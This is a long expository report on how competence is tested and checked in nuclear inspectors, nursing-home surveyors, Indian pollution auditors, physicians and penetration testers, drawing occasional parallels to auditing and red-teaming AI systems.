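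The method works because screeners see the bag as an image that software can alter. Analysts who read recorded ultrasonic data also work from a screen, so software might be able to insert artificial cracks into the data they routinely read. Testing an inspector who looks at a bridge from a lift would require a real crack in the steel.

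## Inspectors and auditors who judge organisations

Inspectors of power companies and nursing homes spend much of their time interviewing staff, reading records and deciding whether their findings amount to violations. It is hard to test this work by planting flaws, the way software adds a gun to the X-ray of a real bag, because a regulator can't place a neglected resident in a real nursing home. Regulators therefore test these inspectors mainly on what they know and leave experienced colleagues to judge the rest. In the United States, federal teams also reinspect some nursing homes, which gives a rough idea of how much the first inspectors missed.

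### How the NRC qualifies its own inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires ultrasonic examiners in nuclear plants to pass a blind test, but it qualifies its own inspectors through study, supervised work and an interview. Its *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives new inspectors 24 months to complete a basic stage, a general stage and a technical stage in a specialism such as fire protection or cybersecurity. Each stage has a journal listing the courses, private study and on-the-job training. A supervisor, or a colleague who knows the subject well, signs off the items.

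NRC's *Basic Level Training and Qualification Journal* (2025) includes study activities on the agency's history, the fitness-for-duty rule, the handling of allegations and the enforcement programme. The 2023 edition also lists on-the-job activities on conducting inspections and documenting findings. After the basic stage, the supervisor can certify a trainee to carry out limited inspections under close supervision.

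Some courses end with a written examination, usually with a pass mark of 70%. Trainees who fail can study the material they got wrong and take another examination on it. The trainee's branch chief can accept earlier training and work experience in place of some requirements.

The last step is an oral board of at least three people, who may range from a fellow inspector to a division director. The chair must be a branch chief or above and can't be the candidate's immediate supervisor. For about two hours, the board asks how the candidate would deal with situations in the field. NRC tells board members to limit technical questions and avoid long questioning about facts the candidate could look up. The board can recommend full qualification, more training followed by a second board, or no further attempts. A senior manager then decides.

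An oral board can explore a candidate's judgement, but the candidate only has to describe the work. Someone who explains convincingly how to follow up a suspicious maintenance record may still fail to notice one in a stack of 200. Candidates for a related job, examining reactor operators for their licences, have to administer a complete operating test while a certified chief examiner watches and rates them on a list of attributes.

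The NRC has also developed a more practical route for resident inspectors, who work at a particular power plant. Two focus groups of successful inspectors identified the job's critical tasks, and the NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) turns these into a list of tasks a candidate must do in front of a mentor. The mentor marks each one "met standards" or "not ready yet" and records the reasons. Only four courses or course series are compulsory. Before candidates move to a plant, their branch chief or a designee also watches them do routine inspection work there.

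One task resembles a test with a planted flaw. A mentor or another member of staff presents the candidate with an allegation of the kind a plant worker might make, and the candidate has to recognise it as an allegation, judge how urgent it is and record the details accurately. The examiner knows what the allegation contained and can check what the candidate left out.

The final assessment on this route uses scenarios, which candidates receive 30 to 45 days in advance. They work out how to resolve each issue, then spend two to three hours presenting their answers to a board and taking questions. Each board member records a separate judgement before the group discusses the candidate, so the NRC could calculate how often its assessors agree. However, candidates have time to ask colleagues what to look for, while an inspector walking through a plant gets no advance notice of the issues. The mentors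 who assess the earlier tasks may also have taught the candidate, which makes it harder for them to be impartial.

Qualified inspectors keep their status through refresher and continuing training. Those who change specialism must complete the training for the new one but don't need to face another board. NRC reviews board results, feedback forms and comments from its regions at least once a year to check whether the programme works. These sources can show gaps in the training, but they can't show whether inspectors who did well before the board later found more violations. The results that the chair sends for this review also leave out the inspector's name.

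### The nursing-home surveyors' test

Nursing-home inspectors in the United States, known as surveyors, work mostly for the states. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the two big public health insurance programmes, sets the standards and pays states to check that homes meet them. The best account of how well this works is *Nursing Homes* (2009), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. At the time, states had to survey each home at least every 15 months against about 200 standards. Teams of nurses, social workers, dietitians and other specialists interviewed residents and staff, read medical records and observed care.

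Surveyors have to find each deficiency and also grade it, on a grid that runs from A to L:

| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate jeopardy (actual or potential death or serious injury) | J | K | L |
| Actual harm | G | H | I |
| Potential for more than minimal harm | D | E | F |
| Potential for minimal harm | A | B | C |

GAO calls deficiencies from G to L serious. Survey teams understate a problem, in GAO's terms, when they overlook it or give it too low a letter. A home that gets a G or above on two surveys in a row faces immediate sanctions.

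A person must pass the Surveyor Minimum Qualifications Test (SMQT) to survey independently. It was originally two four-hour tests on consecutive days. CMS had expected specialists in subjects such as diet or pharmacy to keep to their own part of the survey, but they did not, and CMS announced a single four-hour test in *Conversion of Surveyor Minimum Qualifications Test (SMQT)* (2002). CMS then moved the test from paper to computers at more than 200 commercial testing centres (*Automation of Surveyor Minimum Qualifications Test (SMQT) and Clarification of Survey Activities*, 2003).

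CMS's *Federal Minimum Qualifications Standards* (2007) lists the test's subjects, which include the survey process and the law, nursing, nutrition, infection control, residents' rights, and the scope and severity of deficiencies. The test also covers skill in gathering, documenting and integrating information. A computer-based test can include questions about what extracts from a resident's records imply, but it can't assess whether a surveyor walking past a bedroom would notice that the resident can't reach the water.

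People who fail follow an individual training plan and take the test again. Under the 2007 rules, the state could ask CMS for an exception after three failures if it considered the person a highly qualified surveyor. The state had to supply evidence that the person applied the requirements accurately on real surveys, such as evaluations by experienced colleagues who had watched them work. CMS accepted observed work as proof of competence, but asked for it only from people who had repeatedly failed the written test.

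The test is still compulsory. CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Chapter 7* (2026), issued in June, allows surveyors who have not passed to join a team and do tasks they have shown they understand, as long as a surveyor who has passed supervises them. CMS had added guidance on the role of surveyors who have not passed in January. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, CMS said the January changes brought the manual into line with existing practice.

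CMS has also offered states an optional aptitude test for hiring surveyors. According to AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, the agency developed it by identifying surveyors with a reputation for excellence and looking at what made them effective. The attributes included emotional understanding, flexibility and skill with information. A surveyor who can put a frightened resident at ease will probably hear about more problems, and that ability is hard to test with questions on a screen.

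### Re-inspecting homes and watching survey teams

Federal law requires CMS to monitor state surveyors by conducting federal surveys in at least 5% of the nursing homes those surveyors inspect each year.

In a comparative survey, a federal team inspects a nursing home that a state team has recently inspected. It works independently and compares the results only after it has finished. If it finds a deficiency that the state team did not cite, it decides whether the problem existed during the state survey and whether the state team should have cited it. For example, a bedsore that developed last week doesn't count against a survey from last month. In guidance to its staff, CMS set a limit of 60 days between the two surveys.

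In an observational survey, federal surveyors accompany a state team and rate its work. In the period that GAO studied, they rated six areas, including investigation (interviews, observation and collecting evidence) and the team's skill in deciding whether the evidence amounted to a deficiency. Observers can see how a team reaches a wrong conclusion and tell the team soon afterwards, but state surveyors may work more carefully when federal staff are watching.

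CMS has since changed the programme. Boyd (2019) reported in *CMS Federal Surveyors Focus Areas* that CMS was piloting a replacement for the old observational surveys. In the 2025 version, federal surveyors still accompany state teams, on what CMS calls resource and support surveys. CMS planned two to ten comparative surveys of residents' care in each state that year, according to LeadingAge New York's *CMS Updates Guidance on Federal Monitoring Surveys* (2025).

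Those numbers are too small to judge a state on one year's results. Suppose a state's teams miss a serious deficiency in 25% of the homes they survey. The state would have a 56% chance of a clean record with two comparative surveys (0.75²) and about a 6% chance with ten. Neither two nor ten surveys would be enough to judge an individual surveyor, because each comparison covers a whole team's work.

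### How much state surveyors missed

GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) reports that about 15% of comparative surveys from 2002 to 2007 found at least one serious deficiency that the state team had not cited. The rate varied widely by state, from zero in seven states to at least 25% in nine. State teams missed less serious problems much more often. About 70% of comparative surveys found at least one uncited deficiency at levels D to F, where there is potential for more than minimal harm.

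These rates are shares of all re-inspected homes, many of which may have had no serious deficiency to miss, so they don't give the chance that a surveyor misses a given deficiency. If state teams missed a serious deficiency in 15 of every 100 re-inspected homes, they would have missed one in half of the homes that had any if 30 did, and in a quarter if 60 did.

CMS could get closer to a probability of detection (POD) from the same surveys. It could take the deficiencies that federal surveyors found and judged to have existed at the time of the state survey, then calculate the share that the state team had cited. The result would probably overstate how much the state teams detect, because both teams tend to find the obvious problems and nobody counts the ones that both missed. The federal team's findings are also a matter of judgement, because surveyors can't confirm them the way researchers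 can by cutting open test pieces after a trial.

Results from observational surveys matched these to some extent on which states do worse, though federal surveyors carry out both checks. Nationally, about 8% of state teams were rated below satisfactory on each of two tasks, investigation and deciding on deficiencies. In the nine states with the most missed serious deficiencies, the averages were 12% for investigation and 17% for deciding. In the ten states with the fewest, the average was 4% for each.

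GAO also compared observational surveys with the states' ordinary surveys. In a third of the homes, state teams cited more serious deficiencies on average when federal staff were present, and in those homes the ordinary surveys cited 83% fewer. This may mean that state teams look harder, or cite more readily, when someone is watching. But the 83% exaggerates the effect of being watched, because GAO calculated it only for the homes where state teams cited more with federal staff present.

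In December 2005, GAO reported that disagreements between federal and state surveys had declined overall since 1998 but had risen between 2002 and 2004. In five large states where citations for serious deficiencies had fallen sharply, 8% to 33% of comparative surveys found serious deficiencies that state surveyors had missed, so the fall in citations didn't necessarily mean that homes had improved.

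National rates for the years after 2007 are hard to find. GAO later reported that CMS had reduced some of its oversight, partly because it had more to oversee with limited staff and money. GAO also found that CMS had not monitored how this affected its ability to assess the quality of homes. The 15% figure measures surveyors who worked almost 20 years ago under an older survey method, so today's rate could be better or worse.

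### Why qualified surveyors understate problems

GAO sent a questionnaire to 3,819 surveyors in 2008 and reports that 98.2% of the 2,340 who replied had passed the SMQT. Because nearly all of them had passed, passing can't explain why some missed more than others.

The test may still keep out people who would have done much worse. Scores might also predict performance among those who passed, but GAO asked only whether people had passed. The 2007 rules require states to keep a permanent record of the date of every attempt, so a researcher could start by checking whether teams with several members who needed repeat attempts missed more in comparative surveys.

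GAO asked surveyors and the directors of state survey agencies what they thought caused understatement. Fifty directors replied.

| Reported problem | Surveyors | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the survey method led to errors at least sometimes | 46% | 36% |
| Surveyors needed more training to apply CMS guidance | 40% | 58% |
| Confusion over "actual harm" contributed at least sometimes | – | 44% |
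| Inexperienced surveyors led to understatement at least sometimes | – | Nearly two-thirds |
| Predictable surveys contributed at least sometimes | – | 18% |

Many complaints concerned the guidance. Two of the standards each had more than 50 pages of it, and one director said the manual was too big to carry around a home. The definition of actual harm excluded practices with only "limited consequence to the resident", which left directors unsure how to grade dehydration that a hospital had reversed. Two equally observant surveyors could give that case different letters. Better guidance seemed to help, as only 5% of surveyors found the guidance on pressure ulcers insufficient after CMS revised it, compared with 21% for pain management, which CMS had not yet revised.

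Workload was another common complaint. Surveyors and directors said that the method involved too many tasks, and nearly three-quarters of directors reported always or frequently being short of staff. CMS had begun introducing a new method in which software on a tablet guides surveyors through a larger sample of residents and structured interviews. Surveyors who used it cited more deficiencies, but an independent evaluation did not find that it made surveys more accurate. All eight directors who had started using it expected more consistent surveys, but only three expected less understatement, which can persist when surveyors consistently miss the same problems.

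States that were short of staff also relied on new surveyors. Directors blamed inexperience, whereas years of experience made no visible difference to how ultrasonic examiners and bridge inspectors performed. These findings may be compatible, because inspectors may learn a great deal in their first two years and rather little after that. The directors were worried about surveyors with less than two years in the job, and the ultrasonic study had left beginners out.

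Training had the clearest link with federal results. In the nine states with the most missed serious deficiencies, 29% of surveyors said that their initial training had not prepared them to cite the right scope and severity, compared with 16% in the ten states with the fewest. Other differences between the states could explain this gap, and surveyors who knew that their state did badly may have been more likely to blame their training. More than half of directors thought that experienced surveyors also needed further training on scope and severity, but GAO found that 22% of state agencies did not require ongoing training for surveyors who had passed the test.

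Supervisors could have corrected some understated findings, but they reviewed surveys with serious deficiencies more often than surveys with minor ones, and surveyors most often understated problems at the lower levels. Supervisors also can't correct a finding that was never written down, for example when nobody noticed that a resident was losing weight.

Some surveyors didn't cite problems they found. In five states, 40% of surveyors reported that their agency had at least one practice of not citing certain deficiencies. In four states, over 40% said that the dispute process favoured home operators over residents. Directors in seven states said that pressure from the industry or legislators may have compromised surveys. GAO considered these isolated cases and pointed out that surveyors may not cite a deficiency if they expect their agency to drop it later.

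All these explanations are opinions from people inside the system, and GAO could not measure how many missed deficiencies each cause produced. The figures for missed deficiencies do not help to separate the causes either, because a bedsore is missing from the report whether the surveyor overlooked it or saw it and kept quiet.

### Auditors who know the right answer

A competence test measures what people can do when they are trying to get the right answer. In many industries, the organisation that needs an audit chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again may not try to get the right answer. The same concern applies to AI auditors paid by developers.

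Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied the problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured the pollution from their chimneys and waste pipes and reported to the state regulator. In a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, the researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

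The new system changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, covering about 20% of the auditors' readings.
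- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Repeating a random fifth of the readings is enough to make systematic cheating risky. If an auditor invents ten readings, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that the repeats will include at least one of them.

The researchers also re-measured plants under the old system and found the audits there highly unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gases, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

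Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a reading met the standard when it did not. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups during the experiment, and they reported more truthfully under the new system, so the result did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. A stricter examination would have made little difference, because these auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution and would have passed it, then gone back to misreporting readings.

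The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If emissions follow a bell curve, that would move an average plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate readings.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not establish how much each one contributed. Random assignment and central payment removed auditors' reason to please the plant, re-measurement made lying risky, and the higher fee let auditors afford to do the work. A regulator that copied only one of these changes might get much less benefit. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than the quality of care in a nursing home. A second team can put a probe into the same chimney and take another reading, but two teams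 of surveyors may disagree about what counts as harm.

Where readings can be re-measured, the pattern of errors also helps show whether auditors need training or different incentives. Auditors who lack skill usually get some readings too high and others too low. In Gujarat the errors mostly favoured the plants that were paying the auditors. GAO's figures for nursing homes can't be used this way because they cover only problems that state surveyors missed or graded too low. If CMS also published how often federal teams thought a state had cited a problem that wasn't there or graded one too severely, it would be easier to tell confused surveyors from reluctant ones.

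## Hiring research and physician licensing: written scores against later performance

Employers and medical authorities have compared large numbers of people's test scores with their later work, which inspection agencies rarely do. In these studies, written tests predict later performance fairly well. But the studies judge performance by complaints, sanctions, patient deaths and supervisors' opinions, and none counts how many flaws a person found or missed.

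### Job knowledge tests and work samples

In hiring research, a job knowledge test is a written exam on the subject matter of a job, and a work sample is a hands-on assessment. For more than 20 years, the standard source on how well each predicts performance was a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They estimated that work samples predict performance slightly better, with a predictive validity of 0.54 compared with 0.48 for job knowledge tests.

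Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) revised the validity estimates for hiring methods in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Most estimates fell, and job knowledge tests moved ahead of work samples. In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), they compared the old and new figures and stressed how much results vary between studies.

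| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Range for the middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| General cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

The lead for job knowledge tests is uncertain because the two ranges overlap heavily. Their low ends are almost the same, so an employer who wants to avoid a poor test would have little reason to prefer either. Years of experience barely predicted performance, which fits the findings on ultrasonic examiners and bridge inspectors.

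The figures for the two kinds of test come from separate sets of studies. For job knowledge, Sackett and colleagues used 59 studies of tests written for the specific job, with an average raw correlation of 0.31. The average was 0.22 across all 164 studies in the same review, including some where the test had little to do with the job. For work samples, they used 54 studies with an average raw correlation of 0.26.

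The researchers then corrected for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, and their ratings correlate at around 0.60. This noise lowers the correlation between ratings and test scores, so researchers divide the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. For job knowledge tests, that gives 0.31 / √0.60 = 0.40. Some researchers put the reliability at 0.52, which would give 0.43. The same kind of correction raised the work-sample correlation from 0.26 to 0.33.

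### How a correction inflated the older estimates

Researchers usually correct for range restriction as well, and Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviewers made this correction far too large. Suppose ten companies study the same written test, and each finds a correlation of 0.40 with job performance after correcting for unreliable ratings. Two of them gave the test to applicants and hired the top-scoring half. The other eight gave it to existing staff, whom they had hired years earlier by interview.

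At the first two companies, the standard deviation of scores among the people hired is only about 0.6 times that of all applicants. The range-restriction formula from the first section, turned round, gives the correlation among all applicants:

r = r′ / √(u² + r′²(1 − u²))

With r′ = 0.40 and u = 0.6, r is 0.40 / 0.68, or 0.59.

The other eight companies did not use the test to choose staff, so their staff's scores vary less than applicants' scores only to the extent that people who interview well also do well on the test. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.5 between different selection methods. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation among staff is at least 0.9 of the applicants', unless the company hired fewer than one applicant in ten. The right correction for this narrower range would usually be under 10%, and Sackett and colleagues prefer to make none.

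Only the first two companies have applicants' scores, so only they can calculate u. Earlier reviewers would have applied their u to all ten companies, for an average of 0.59. Correcting only the two companies that need it gives an average of (2 × 0.59 + 8 × 0.40) / 10, or 0.44. The proportions are realistic, since about 80% of the studies in these reviews tested existing staff.

The correction inflated the estimate for general cognitive ability more than any other. EPRI's aptitude test for ultrasonic examiners also measures this ability. Hunter had used the correction to raise the estimate from 0.36 to 0.51, although the employers in the underlying studies had not used the scores to hire anyone. Sackett and colleagues cite a later review of 113 studies from this century, which put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.23.

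The range correction explains less of the fall for job knowledge tests and work samples. Schmidt and Hunter's figure for job knowledge came from a 1972 report on the petroleum industry, and their figure for work samples came from a 1974 review. Sackett and colleagues replaced both with figures from newer, broader reviews. The correction in the job knowledge review was based on an assumption, made without data, that employers hired the top half of scorers, and Sackett and colleagues dropped that correction. The work-sample review had made no range correction because 53 of its 54 studies tested existing staff.

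### Replies to the new estimates

Oh, Le and Roth replied that range restriction can matter among existing staff under some conditions. Sackett and colleagues, whose article recounts the exchange, agree but consider those conditions rare, because the company would need to have hired at most 10% of applicants using a method that correlates above 0.70 with the test. They accept that leaving out the correction may make their estimates slightly too low, but prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate.

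Many practitioners were relieved, because they had never been able to match the older figures in their own companies. Others worried about telling clients that tests were weaker than advertised. Sackett and colleagues replied that most employers combine several methods. Across all combinations of five common ones, the average validity fell only from 0.51 to 0.47. Those five excluded job knowledge tests and work samples, so the calculation can't show how much an employer would gain by using both.

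### What the hiring figures leave open

Even a validity of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in workers' performance, and work samples account for 11%.

In these studies, "performance" usually means a supervisor's overall rating, and researchers often don't report what the rating covers. It may include helping colleagues and staying out of trouble as well as doing the work correctly. A weld inspector who writes well and works fast could get a high rating despite missing cracks.

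A supervisor's rating also reflects what people usually do, whereas a hands-on assessment measures what they can do when they try. In the 1980s, US Army researchers had soldiers do tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer recorded each step. Sackett and colleagues describe this as a measure of maximum performance, because most soldiers would make an effort for a short time under observation. Work-sample scores might correlate more strongly with results like these than with supervisors' ratings.

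Sackett and colleagues see no clear reason why a knowledge test for accountants should predict better than one for engineers. Inspection could be an exception, because someone may know exactly what a crack looks like and still overlook one. The two averages come from different people in different jobs, so the gap between 0.40 and 0.33 may have nothing to do with the format of the test. A fair comparison would require giving both tests to the same people.

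### Canadian physicians and later complaints

In the 1990s, Canadian physicians took a written examination and a separate clinical skills examination. The written examination had about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 clinical problems, which asked only about decisions where a mistake could harm the patient. Candidates wrote in their answers to the clinical problems or chose them from a menu. In the clinical skills examination, they saw 20 standardised patients (people trained to act out a case) for five or ten minutes each while a physician marked the candidate against a checklist.

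Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed all 3,424 physicians who took the clinical examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By March 2005, these physicians had practised for a combined 22,585 years, and medical regulators had received 1,116 complaints about them and upheld 696. About 17% of the physicians had at least one upheld complaint, mostly about communication or quality of care.

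Range restriction is milder here than in most studies of licensed people because the clinical examination was new and 52 physicians who never passed it still received licences.

The table below gives the change in the complaint rate for a score two standard deviations lower. The researchers adjusted for sex, specialty, province and whether the physician had trained abroad.

| Part of the examination | Reliability | All upheld complaints | Quality-of-care complaints |
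|---|---|---|---|
| Written: multiple choice | 0.91 | +25% | +29% (could be chance) |
| Written: clinical decisions | 0.64 | +51% | +77% |
| Clinical: communication | 0.41 | +38% | +38% |
| Clinical: taking a history and examining the patient | 0.66 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Clinical: problem-solving | 0.54 | No clear change | No clear change |

The written questions about clinical decisions predicted complaints better than any part of the clinical examination. Communication scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with the overall written score, and they still predicted complaints after the researchers adjusted for the clinical-decision score. After that adjustment, scoring in the lowest quarter for communication explained a further 9% of upheld complaints.

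The communication score might have predicted later performance better if the examiners had assessed communication in more cases. They did so in only three or four of the 20, and Tamblyn and colleagues estimated that a sound pass-or-fail decision needs 10 to 14. By the Spearman–Brown formula, increasing the number of cases from 3.5 to 12 would raise the score's reliability from 0.41 to about 0.70. The Medical Council of Canada, which ran the examination and helped fund the study, had already added cases by the time the results appeared.

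The scores are much less useful for judging an individual physician. Physicians in the lowest quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 in the highest quarter. But the 853 physicians in the lowest quarter had only 236 upheld complaints between them, so at least 72% had none. Refusing a licence to everyone in that quarter would have kept out far more physicians without upheld complaints than with them.

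Complaints also depend on what patients notice. A patient knows when a doctor is rude but may never learn that the doctor missed an early tumour. Busy physicians may also attract more complaints because they see more people, and the researchers could count years of practice but not how many patients each physician saw.

### Sanctions in Britain and deaths in Pennsylvania

In British data, clinical examinations predicted later sanctions better than written ones did. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) linked the results of five postgraduate examinations, three written and two clinical, to sanctions by the General Medical Council, the UK regulator. Each examination had between 17,365 and 37,358 doctors. Sanctioned doctors had scored 0.68 standard deviations lower on average than other doctors. Doctors with scores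 near the very bottom were about 12 times as likely to have a sanction as those near the very top.

Written and clinical scores each predicted sanctions independently, and the clinical scores did so significantly better. However, sanctions are rare and often concern conduct, dishonesty or a criminal conviction, none of which an exam mark can directly measure. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that the habits needed to study and practise medicine well overlap with those that keep a doctor out of trouble. The study counted any sanction between 2008 and 2017, so a few may have come before the examination.

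In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025), Abulela, Jurich and colleagues studied 150,907 patients hospitalized in Pennsylvania with a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. They averaged each physician's scores on the separate parts, or Steps, of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). An average score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital, after adjustment for how ill the patients were and for differences between physicians and hospitals.

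About 27 in every 1,000 patients died, so a 6% reduction in the odds would lower that to roughly 25. The plausible range for the reduction is 1% to 11%. Physicians accounted for about 5% of the variation in deaths and hospitals for 12%, so even a perfect test of physicians could not have predicted much of that variation. Adding the licensing scores to the model barely changed the unexplained variation between physicians.

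The result is also not fully independent. Abulela and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study by Norcini and colleagues, which had found a reduction of 5.5%, using a method that better accounts for patients sharing a physician and a hospital. Several of Abulela's team work for the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which co-sponsors the examination. Wakeford and colleagues cite a separate 2014 finding by Norcini's team that patients of foreign-trained physicians with lower scores had higher death rates a decade later.

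Critics doubt that a patient's death is strong evidence about one physician's examination score, because hospital care is teamwork. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* makes this argument and cites a systematic review that found minimal correlation between scores on two of the written Steps and supervisors' ratings during training. Scores could still be related to patient deaths, because a supervisor may rate a trainee on reliability and manner, while knowledge makes a small difference to thousands of treatment decisions.

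### Why the United States dropped its clinical examination

In 2004, the NBME introduced Step 2 Clinical Skills, a standardised-patient test much like Canada's. Critics objected early on to the cost. Candidates had to travel to one of five cities, some from abroad, according to Osmosis' *USMLE® Step 2 CS and COMLEX-USA® Level 2-PE Canceled*. A petition to abolish the exam drew 16,000 signatures, on the grounds that it cost too much and there was no good evidence it had improved patient safety or public trust.

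The fewer candidates fail an examination, the more it costs to find each one. In the Canadian study, 6.7% of the physicians failed the clinical examination at the first attempt. At that rate, about 15 people pay for the test and travel to it for every one who fails. Most of those who fail will pass later. The expense is easier to defend if those who fail would have harmed patients or if failing makes them improve.

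Some evidence suggested that such scores predict performance. An earlier study cited by Wakeford and colleagues found that scores for gathering and interpreting information on Step 2 predicted supervisors' ratings of how trainees took histories and examined patients. Tamblyn and colleagues had recommended that Canada copy the separate pass mark for communication in the US test. But none of this answers the critics' main objection, because a score can predict complaints without the examination preventing any. Tamblyn and colleagues left the question of whether retraining low scorers helps to future research.

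The NBME and its co-sponsor, the Federation of State Medical Boards, suspended the Step 2 Clinical Skills examination in spring 2020 because of the pandemic and planned to bring back a better version within 12 to 18 months. They considered using technology to reduce the risk of infection, according to *Evolution of Clinical Skills Assessment in the USMLE* (2021). On 26 January 2021, they abandoned the plan, citing rapid changes in medical education, practice and technology (USMLE, 2021). In USMLE's *Discontinuing Step 2 Clinical Skills* (2021), David Johnson, speaking for the sponsors, said that the pandemic, the cost and doubts about the test's value all contributed to the decision and that no single factor was decisive.

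No national clinical test replaced the USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills exam. US medical schools already ran their own examinations with standardised patients near the end of clinical training, and supporters of ending the national exam saw no need for students to take both. But in AAFP's *Sponsors End USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam*, Karen Mitchell of the American Academy of Family Physicians noted that the quality of the schools' tests varied, and she expected the sponsors to work with schools to make them more standard. Until that happens, the school that taught the student also decides whether the student's clinical skills are good enough, much as an employer judges its own staff under SNT-TC-1A.

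In Britain, by contrast, all medical schools include clinical assessments in their final examinations, and the General Medical Council planned to keep them in its new national licensing assessment.

### What each format picked up

In *The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2009), the Canadian researchers later compared scores on the same examinations with 12 measures of care. The overall written score and the communication score were each linked to six of the measures, but not to the same six.

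Other physicians had reviewed the practices of 208 randomly chosen members of the group and judged 15 unsatisfactory. A multiple-choice score two standard deviations lower was associated with about eight times the risk of an unsatisfactory review, while communication scores had no clear link to the results. The eightfold figure is very imprecise because there were only 15 failures. Still, reviewers who read a physician's records may notice gaps in knowledge that patients can't see.

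The effects of knowledge and communication skill are easier to tell apart in the results on blood-pressure treatment. Patients of physicians with high written scores were less likely to stop their medication in the first two months, partly because those physicians adjusted the drugs and doses more often, which apparently helped them find the right treatment. Among patients who continued past two months, those whose physicians had scored well on communication were less likely to stop over the next four months.

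Some of these links are probably coincidences, because testing seven scores against 12 outcomes makes 84 comparisons, and about four of those would look significant by chance. Oddly, male physicians with higher written scores prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics for viral infections, while female physicians with higher scores tended to prescribe fewer.

The part of the clinical examination most relevant to inspection work covers taking a history and examining the patient. A standardised patient can have a symptom that the candidate must uncover, much as an inspector must find a planted flaw. Yet scores on this part were linked to only one of the 12 outcomes. Physicians who did well ordered fewer diagnostic mammograms, which may mean fewer unnecessary tests.

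The score may have failed because of how the examiners marked it. Tamblyn and colleagues suggested that marking should concentrate on the information that matters most in each case and that physicians tend to miss. The visual-inspection checklist described earlier had the same weakness. The outcomes may also have been a poor match for the score, because the researchers found it hard to identify any that depended on a good history or physical examination.

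The clinical-decision questions predicted complaints better than ordinary multiple choice, despite being less reliable. Certifying bodies could use similar questions in their written exams. For example, they could give ultrasonic inspectors a recorded signal and ask whether to report it, scan again or dismiss it, instead of asking how sound reflects from a crack.

Better questions would test an inspector's decisions about a signal that someone else has already picked out, but not whether the inspector would have noticed it during a long scan. Neither hiring research nor physician licensing measures that ability. Airport screening is a closer comparison, and there scores on a written questionnaire were only weakly related to skill at spotting weapons. The questionnaire covered rules rather than X-ray images, so a written test built around images might predict that skill better.

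## Penetration testers: multiple-choice and laboratory examinations

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission and report how they did it. Like weld inspectors, they have to find weaknesses that nobody has pointed out. Few established occupations are more like adversarial testing of AI, in which evaluators try to make a system misbehave.

EC-Council issues the Certified Ethical Hacker (CEH) certificate and OffSec issues the OSCP+. Both organizations also sell training. CREST, a British non-profit whose members are testing companies, runs the other two examinations in the table.

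| Examination | What the candidate does | Time allowed | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEH | Answers 125 multiple-choice questions | 4 hours | 60% to 85%, depending on the version |
| OSCP+ | Breaks into six prepared machines and writes a report | 23 hours 45 minutes, plus 24 hours for the report | 70 points out of 100 |
| CREST Registered Penetration Tester (CRT) | Examines a prepared network and several web applications | 2.5 hours | 60% in each of the two parts |
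| CREST Certified Tester – Infrastructure (CCT INF) | Answers multiple-choice questions, writes about a scenario and examines a prepared network | 1 hour, 2 hours and 3 hours | Two thirds in each component |

### A certificate from a multiple-choice paper

CEH candidates need either two years' work in information security or an official training course, according to EC-Council's *Certified Ethical Hacker*. Someone who has completed the course can therefore take the exam without having tested a real system.

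EC-Council tries out its questions on a sample group, rates how hard each one is and sets a separate pass mark for each version of the exam, ranging from 75 to 107 correct answers. This is fairer than a fixed pass mark, such as the 70% on the CSWIP theory papers for weld inspectors, because nobody fails just for getting a harder set of questions.

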